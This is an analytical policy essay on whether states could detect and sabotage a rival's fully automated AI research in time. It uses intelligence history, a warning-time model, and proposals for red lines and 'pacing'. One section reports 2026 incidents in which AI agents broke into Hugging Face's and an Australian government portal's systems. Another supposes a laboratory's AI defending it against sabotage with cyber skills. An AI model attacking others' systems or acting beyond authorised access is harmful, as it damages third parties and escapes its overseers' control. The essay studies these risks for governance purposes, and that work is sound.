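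Truman heard on 9 September 1949 about abnormal radioactivity whose cause was still uncertain (Burr, 2019). He announced the Soviet atomic test on 23 September, 25 days after it happened. Three days before the announcement, a CIA paper still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, so part of the agency was repeating the old forecast while other officials were confirming that it was wrong.

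Within a month, Moscow first concealed its progress on the bomb and then exaggerated it. It kept the test secret because it did not want to give the Americans a reason to speed up their own weapons work. After Truman exposed the test, Moscow tried to suggest that it had had the bomb since 1947.

The comparison fails on the physical evidence. A nuclear explosion releases particles that scientists can collect thousands of kilometres away and identify in a laboratory, but automated research releases nothing similar. The Americans in 1949 also needed only to find out about the bomb, not to stop the test. Under MAIM, confirmation 25 days after the event might be too late to be useful.

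### Iraq's weapons in 2002

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and was making chemical ones again. After the invasion, investigators found that all three judgments were wrong. The presidential commission that examined the failure explains how the analysts made these mistakes in the Iraq chapter of its report, *Case Study*.

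Analysts started from the reasonable hypothesis that Iraq, which had used chemical weapons and hidden weapons programmes before, was probably doing so again. Over time the hypothesis "hardened into a presumption", and analysts began to demand proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. Some took contradictory evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding things well, so no evidence could lower their estimate of the probability that it had them.

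Most agencies thought that Iraq wanted some high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The tubes could have served that purpose, but they had the same material and exactly the same dimensions as the tubes in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq said that the new tubes were for rockets too, and analysts called this a cover story. They had concentrated on whether Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges and neglected how likely Iraq was to buy the same tubes for rockets. Analysts could make the same error with a large order of AI chips, since a company could use them for automated research and would also want them for almost everything else.

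Nearly all the evidence for mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one man, whom the agencies called Curveball, and he had made it up. The president's daily intelligence briefing made the problem worse because, the commission found, a steady run of reports on one subject looked like confirmation even when every report came from the same source. If an employee of an AI laboratory told the same rumour to a journalist, an investor and a foreign diplomat, their three reports could likewise be mistaken for independent evidence.

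Part of the explanation is an earlier mistake in the opposite direction. In November 1990, analysts thought Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, partly because they had not detected an organised programme. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been much closer, and the embarrassment made them readier to believe in hidden weapons for the next decade. A published CIA review found that the 2002 judgements relied heavily on information from before late 1998 and on untested assumptions, and that they rested almost entirely on technical analysis. If a government failed to notice one rival automating its research, its analysts would probably be too ready to infer automation for years afterwards.

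Iraq differs from the AI case in several ways. Iraq had little to show because it had stopped its weapons programs, while the leading Chinese and American laboratories are openly trying to automate more of their research. A prior based on their stated aims is sounder than one based on a dictator's past. A laboratory can also automate its research by degrees, whereas a weapons stockpile either exists or does not. Finally, China and the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iraq could not, so a government that was equally wrong about either could face far worse consequences.

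### DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025

Senior American officials said that DeepSeek's R1 surprised them, though much of the evidence had been public. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article, lists signs going back to 2023. Chinese media had written admiring profiles of the company and its ambition to build AGI, and SemiAnalysis, a private research firm, had published several pieces on its capabilities. DeepSeek was also based in Hangzhou, which offered AI developers large subsidies for computing power.

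These signs are less impressive than they seem in hindsight. One was a "massive" office of 1,950 square metres, about the size of a supermarket. Many Chinese start-ups must have had flattering profiles and local subsidies without producing anything that worried the US government. To know whether the signs were useful, an analyst would have to count those companies too, like the 95 laboratories in the earlier example that had stopped hiring for other reasons. The technical reports were better evidence, because they would have been less likely to appear if the company had nothing new.

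The surprise led to an overreaction. Commentators called R1 a "Sputnik moment", and Nvidia lost close to $600 billion in market value, according to Business Now. But in April, Fist (2025) told Congress in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* that DeepSeek's best models were about eight months behind the American frontier. He said the government's first reaction had relied entirely on DeepSeek's own account of what its models could do, because no government team was ready to check it. DeepSeek put the chip costs of training V3, the model released just before R1, at $5.6 million, and Fist thought V3 probably was cheaper than its American equivalents. A House committee later concluded that DeepSeek had very likely copied from American models and reported that it appeared to use tens of thousands of restricted chips, according to HSToday. If so, the $5.6 million figure is a poor measure of the resources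 DeepSeek needed.

This case calls for caution for two reasons. First, no public inquiry has established what the intelligence agencies knew. The Cipher Brief mentions reports that some Pentagon employees were using DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024, so the failure may have been in warning senior officials rather than in noticing DeepSeek. Second, DeepSeek wanted attention. It published its research and released its models for free, so outsiders could test its claims within days. A laboratory that had just automated its research would have no product to release at that point, and it would have good reason to keep quiet if it feared sabotage.

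## Whether the evidence could arrive in time

Under MAIM, a government aims to stop its rival, so even a correct warning can come too late. How long the government has to act depends on how fast the rival's research moves once people no longer direct it.

### A model of warning time

Warning time is the time from full automation to a decisive lead, minus the time the observing government needs to detect the change, confirm it, decide what to do and act. A lead is decisive when the other side can no longer stop the project or catch up. If warning time is negative, the response comes too late.

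Suppose the automated laboratory improves its AI *s* times as fast as today's pace, a decisive lead is *L* months of progress at today's pace, and the response takes *R* months. If the two sides start level and the observer's research continues at today's pace, the laboratory gains *s* − 1 months of lead every month. The warning time is then *L*/(*s* − 1) − *R* months.

Suppose that a three-year lead is decisive and that the response takes five months: two to detect the automation, and one each to confirm it, decide what to do and act. If automation makes the rival's research ten times as fast, the rival gains nine months of lead each month and reaches three years in 36/9 = 4 months, a month before the response is complete. If it makes research three times as fast, the rival needs 18 months, which leaves 13 to spare.

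| Speed-up | Months until a three-year lead | Warning time if three years is decisive | If one year is decisive | If six years is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 36 | 31 | 7 | 67 |
| 3 times | 18 | 13 | 1 | 31 |
| 5 times | 9 | 4 | −2 | 13 |
| 10 times | 4 | −1 | −3.7 | 3 |
| 20 times | 1.9 | −3.1 | −4.4 | −1.2 |

Five months is an optimistic figure for the response. Most signs that outsiders can routinely monitor take three months or more to appear, so detection in two months would need a good source or some luck. Confirmation can be slow even with physical evidence. According to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, even after aircraft had collected radioactive samples from the 1949 Soviet atomic test, "some high-level doubters" in Washington accepted the news only when they had seen more intelligence.

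The month allowed for action also covers only one step of escalation. If a covert operation fails and the government spends another month preparing a stronger one, a rival with a tenfold speed-up gains nine more months of lead. Even if an operation succeeds, the effects may not last. MIRI points out that a developer who discovers tampering can restart from an earlier copy of the model.

The speed-up affects the warning time most. With a tenfold speed-up, halving the response time adds 2.5 months of warning, doubling the lead that counts as decisive adds 4, and halving the speed-up adds 5. The speed-up is also the hardest of the three to estimate. Going from twofold to tenfold cuts the warning time by 32 months, while even an instant response would add only 5. The size of a decisive lead is almost as hard to estimate, because nobody knows whether overpowering a nuclear state would take one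 year of AI progress or six.

The model also assumes that research jumps to its new speed on the day of full automation. If research instead sped up steadily, reaching ten times its original speed after a year, a three-year lead would take nearly ten months to build. A response that took five months would then arrive in time, provided that the observer noticed the gradual start.

But research can also speed up before full automation, in which case some of the lead already exists when full automation begins. Suppose a laboratory where people still make the decisions runs at three times today's pace for a year. It gains 24 months of lead without crossing a red line set at full automation. If it then automates fully and reaches a tenfold speed-up, it needs only about six weeks to gain the remaining 12 months of a 36-month lead.

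### How fast people expect it to go

Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they say would give rivals "plenty of time to disrupt". That range is too wide to support their conclusion. With the tenfold speed-up that "Superintelligence Strategy" uses as its example, a rival could build a three-year lead in about four months, which is enough time to respond only for a government that already has good sources and a plan.

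They contrast their view with that of David Abecassis, who they say believes a recursion could take days to weeks. Abecassis doesn't give that figure in his essay for MIRI, but he writes that some people find it plausible that a recursion would go too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. His own objection, which holds even at the slower pace, is that a state which waits until its rival deploys AI systems capable of a recursion is reacting as late as it possibly could, and that this "leaves little margin for error". The essay is part of a series whose authors speak for themselves, so it should be read as his view rather than MIRI's position.

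The fastest estimate in this debate comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described a fast takeoff in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as one lasting "minutes, hours, or days". Arnold cites Bostrom in his AI Frontiers commentary but doesn't predict a fast takeoff. He argues that both governments know one is possible, and that this alone makes each more nervous about what it might be missing.

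A laboratory would need an extraordinary speed-up to gain a large lead in days or weeks. To gain three years in two weeks, it would have to work about 79 times faster than today. It would have to finish three years' worth of experiments in that time, including any large training runs, or its AI would have to find a way to do without most of them. This seems unlikely while AI research depends on large experiments. However, one brilliant idea could produce a sudden jump without a sustained speed-up. Delaney accepts that this could catch China unawares, but thinks such a jump would be surprising given how steady progress has been.

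Delaney also argues that a recursion could be too fast for the rival to react or too slow for the leader to gain a decisive advantage, a point the warning-time model leaves out. He expects a takeoff somewhere in between, lasting months to years, which would probably give China time to notice and respond.

The width of that middle ground depends on when the rival can start its own recursion. Suppose the leader begins eight months ahead, which is how far Fist and colleagues estimate Chinese models usually trail American ones. The rival reaches the same level eight months later, automates its own research and then moves just as fast. With a speed-up of *s*, the leader's advantage has by then grown to 8*s* months of progress at today's pace, and it stops growing. If a three-year advantage is decisive, the leader needs a speed-up of at least 4.5 to ever reach it.

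The leader already has eight of the 36 months, so it needs 28 more. A five-month response arrives in time only if 28/(*s* − 1) is at least 5, so the speed-up can be no more than 6.6. On these assumptions, detecting the recursion would make the difference only if the speed-up was between about 4.5 and 6.6, because the rival would catch up without sabotage at lower speed-ups and the warning would come too late at higher ones. A three-month response would raise the upper limit to about 10, and a response of eight months or more would eliminate the range.

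A slower recursion could still give the United States a decisive lead if China lacked the chips to match the American speed-up, because the lead would keep growing. A government that mainly feared an accident would have reason to worry however fast the recursion was.

### What could limit the speed

Adding researchers speeds up research less than proportionally. In the "Superintelligence Strategy" example, the AI systems do a million researcher-years of work every year, a thousand times as much as a hypothetical staff of 1,000 people. If research speed grows with the cube root of labour, the laboratory goes ten times faster and the observing government is a month late. If it grows with the sixth root, the laboratory goes about 3.2 times faster and the government has nearly a year to spare. Either root is a reasonable guess, and it would be hard to tell which was right before somebody had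 built the workforce.

*Lossy self-improvement*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in Interconnects, gives a reason to expect the lower figure. Lambert thinks that the more compute and agents a company puts on a problem, the more of their work will be wasted or repeated. He expects AI models to become central to their own development and to bring momentous changes within a few years, but he expects progress to look closer to a straight line than an exponential curve in retrospect. Copies of the same model may well often have the same ideas, which would support his view. But better models might divide up the work better, which would reduce the waste.

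Chips also limit how fast research can go. If a laboratory has a thousand times as many researchers but the same chips, each researcher can run far fewer experiments, so progress depends on how much they learn from each one. An AI with excellent judgement could still go much faster than people by choosing better experiments, but Anthropic's models did not yet show such judgement in the company's tests.

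Whether the speed-up would then grow or fade depends on how strong the feedback is. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) introduces a paper by nine economists, two of them at METR, that uses simple models to study how AI could accelerate AI R&D. The two METR economists criticise loose use of the term "recursive self-improvement", which can hide the difference between feedback that only helps research and feedback strong enough to keep accelerating it by itself.

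Suppose that each new generation of AI doubles the speed of the laboratory's research, and that each generation requires *k* times as much research as the one before. Each generation then takes *k*/2 times as long as the last. If the first takes six months and *k* is 1.5, the second takes 4.5 months and the third about 3.4, and in theory an unlimited number of generations would fit into two years. If *k* is 2.5, the second takes 7.5 months and the third more than nine, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

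The first generation takes six months in both cases, so an observer could not tell the cases apart by timing that generation. The difference would show only when the second generation arrived, ten and a half months after the start in the explosive case. An observer who waited to be sure the recursion was dangerous would have used more than twice the five months allowed for the whole response.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the same feedback can outweigh diminishing returns across a whole economy. In its model, automated research in one field helps research in others, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research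 and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this as long as automation spreads to other tasks quickly enough.

That simulation fits "months to years" better than "days to weeks", but it doesn't show that a rival would have years to respond, because one country could gain a decisive lead well before the process ends in a singularity. The result also depends partly on the second effect, in which the economy grows and spends more on research. Rivals would notice that growth much more easily than a change inside one laboratory.

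The latest public evidence comes from companies that have not fully automated their research. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, shows that feedback already helps, but not that it could sustain itself. Showing that would require a company's progress to keep accelerating while its chips and staff stayed the same, and the leading companies are adding chips as fast as they can. If full automation could also achieve at most a twofold speed-up, a three-year lead would take three years to open, and spies would have plenty of time to detect the automation. But a twofold speed-up with people in charge is weak evidence of how fast research would go once the last slow human steps disappeared.

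More evidence may not settle the disagreement between people who expect rapid AI progress and sceptics who expect a plateau. Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants on each side could explain away contrary results. If models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, the sceptics saw a basic lack of general intelligence, while those who expected rapid progress saw poor software that somebody would soon fix. If AI automated more research tasks, those who expected rapid progress thought the rest would follow, while the sceptics replied that AI had taken only the tasks easiest to describe and check.

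Toner and colleagues suggest one way to get earlier warning. They order research tasks from engineering, through running experiments and proposing ideas, to setting strategy. Evidence that AI can set strategy may appear only shortly before full automation, but analysts can time how long AI takes to move between the earlier stages. If AI took two years to get from engineering to running experiments and one more to get to proposing ideas, an analyst would have some reason to expect it to set strategy soon, and could start preparing the government before there was anything to detect. In the model, this shortens the response because officials could make some of the decisions in advance.

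### Time between the laboratory and the outside world

A laboratory can have far better AI than its rivals before it can do much with that AI. If turning the lead into power outside the laboratory takes *G* months, and sabotage would still work during that time, an observer gets *G* more months of warning. When research is very fast, nearly all of the warning time comes from this delay. If the delay were six months and a response took five, the observer would have at least a month to spare, however fast the research went.

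Experts convened by Toner and colleagues disagreed about how easily skill at AI research would carry over to other fields, so *G* is uncertain. *G* would be short if an AI needed little data to learn a new task and could practise in simulation.

Counting on this extra time would be risky, because a laboratory could use its AI's cyber skills to defend itself against sabotage. Sabotage could then stop working months before the project produced any new weapons.

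### Delays in the incidents of 2026

The incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers give a loose idea of how long it takes to learn what an AI company's systems are doing. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out.

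Nine days is quick compared with a five-month response. But OpenAI had its own records and still learned that its agents were responsible only after the victim had made the attack public. A foreign intelligence service would have had neither the records nor an easy way to ask for them.

In another case, AI agents intruded on an Australian government portal on 18 June, and the government received a report of it on 10 September, 84 days later. A tenfold speed-up would open a three-year lead in four months, and the delay was more than two-thirds of that time. The dates do not show how much of the delay came from failing to notice the intrusion and how much from failing to report it, but the effect on the government was the same either way.

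Detecting an incident such as an intrusion is easier than detecting automation, because the victim has a reason to investigate and can publish the findings. When a laboratory automates its research, nobody outside is harmed at first. The people who know about it work for the company, and they may have been told to keep quiet or may not agree that anything important has changed.

The comparison could also make detection look slower than it would be. The Australian delay is the time a report took to arrive through official channels, which a spy inside a laboratory would not wait for. A government that already had access to the right internal records might learn of full automation within days. The incidents are therefore a better guide to how quickly voluntary reporting works than to what an intelligence service could achieve.

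### Shortening the response

A government could respond faster if, before any alarm, it defined automated research, agreed on what evidence would confirm it, and had its leaders consider their options. If this cut the response time from five months to three, the government would respond to a tenfold speed-up with a month to spare instead of a month late.

The easiest steps to shorten are the ones that protect against mistakes. Starting sabotage automatically would save nearly two months in the example, but a false alarm would then lead directly to an attack. A government could reasonably prepare to send inspectors, question the rival or protect its own networks at short notice. Preparing to attack before anyone had checked the evidence would be much more dangerous.

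### Drawing the line earlier

The other way to gain time is to respond to something that happens before full automation. Abecassis's proposed red lines, on making advanced chips or concentrating compute in large data centres, would allow this. If a data centre took a year to build and a rival government noticed the work at the start, it would have 12 extra months, and a tenfold speed-up would leave 11 months to spare.

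Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a recursion proves too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, the transparency measures they propose could help states commit to "earlier redlines with wider safety margins". This is a sensible fallback, but it loses one of the main attractions of their original trigger, which was that states could continue ordinary AI research without fear of attack.

A limit set low enough to apply early would also prohibit much ordinary work. If it ruled out the 120 MW that 10,000 automated researchers might draw, it would also rule out a data centre an eighth the size of Colossus 2, even one that only served customers. A rival could get around the limit by spreading its chips over many smaller sites. The limit would also have to fall over time, because better algorithms would let the same chips do more research each year.

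Abecassis asks why states are not already threatening or sabotaging each other to stop AI progress, apart from using export controls. One likely answer is that governments don't think a large data centre is dangerous enough to risk a conflict over. The earlier a state draws the line, the less likely it is that any one project beyond it will lead to a recursion, and the harder it is to justify an attack. A threat against ordinary data centres would therefore be easy to trigger but hard to believe. It would also come partly too late, because the leading companies have already built data centres large enough to run thousands of automated researchers, and enforcing the limit would mean making them shut down equipment they already use.

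Chip manufacture is a better place to draw an early line, because states can restrict supplies without attacking anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja think that production of top AI chips is easy to disrupt, and that a powerful state could cut off the supply for months or even years. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips. China would find it harder to do the same to American companies, so the line would not bind both sides equally. Blocking new chips would also leave existing ones running, so a laboratory that already had enough could continue.

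Both lines would be easier to maintain if states agreed to them. MIRI's *Technical Governance* describes a later report that proposes an international agreement to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. An agreement could reduce the need for threats, but each side would still want to know that the other was complying, and both would have to accept losing the commercial AI that the limits ruled out.

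### Conditional pacing

Fist and colleagues propose a narrower policy, which they call "pacing". A government would first decide which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff away from those activities. The company could use that compute and staff to serve customers, develop new applications, or do research that makes AI safer or helps society withstand its effects.

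This policy would be much less burdensome than a limit on data centres, because it would take effect only if research became dangerous. Fist and colleagues think paced research could still go much faster than research does today. They present the policy partly as an alternative to cruder measures that the public might demand after a serious accident, such as a proposed American ban on new AI data centres, which would stop useful applications along with risky research.

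Pacing would also affect the most important number in the warning-time model. If both countries held their research to three times today's pace, neither could gain a three-year lead in less than 18 months, even if the other stayed at today's pace. If one country then broke the agreement and went to ten times today's pace while the other stayed at three, the cheating country would gain seven months of lead every month. The other would again have only about five months before the lead reached three years. That is just long enough for the five-month response, so the agreement would need to catch cheating quickly.

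Setting the thresholds would take time that governments may not have. Fist and colleagues ask, without answering, how long policymakers would have to choose a course of action if capabilities continued to grow exponentially. They warn that an acceleration could come quickly and "with limited warning". A threshold based on the measured pace of progress would add to the delay, because a change of pace can take several months to stand out from the noise in benchmark scores. Thresholds based on who makes the research decisions could work sooner, but only if officials had access to the laboratory.

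Fist and colleagues also want any policy to avoid putting more cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage. A policy that slowed American companies while Chinese companies carried on would fail that test, as would the reverse. Each government would need to verify that the other's laboratories had moved their chips to other work, which poses the same difficulty as detecting automated research.
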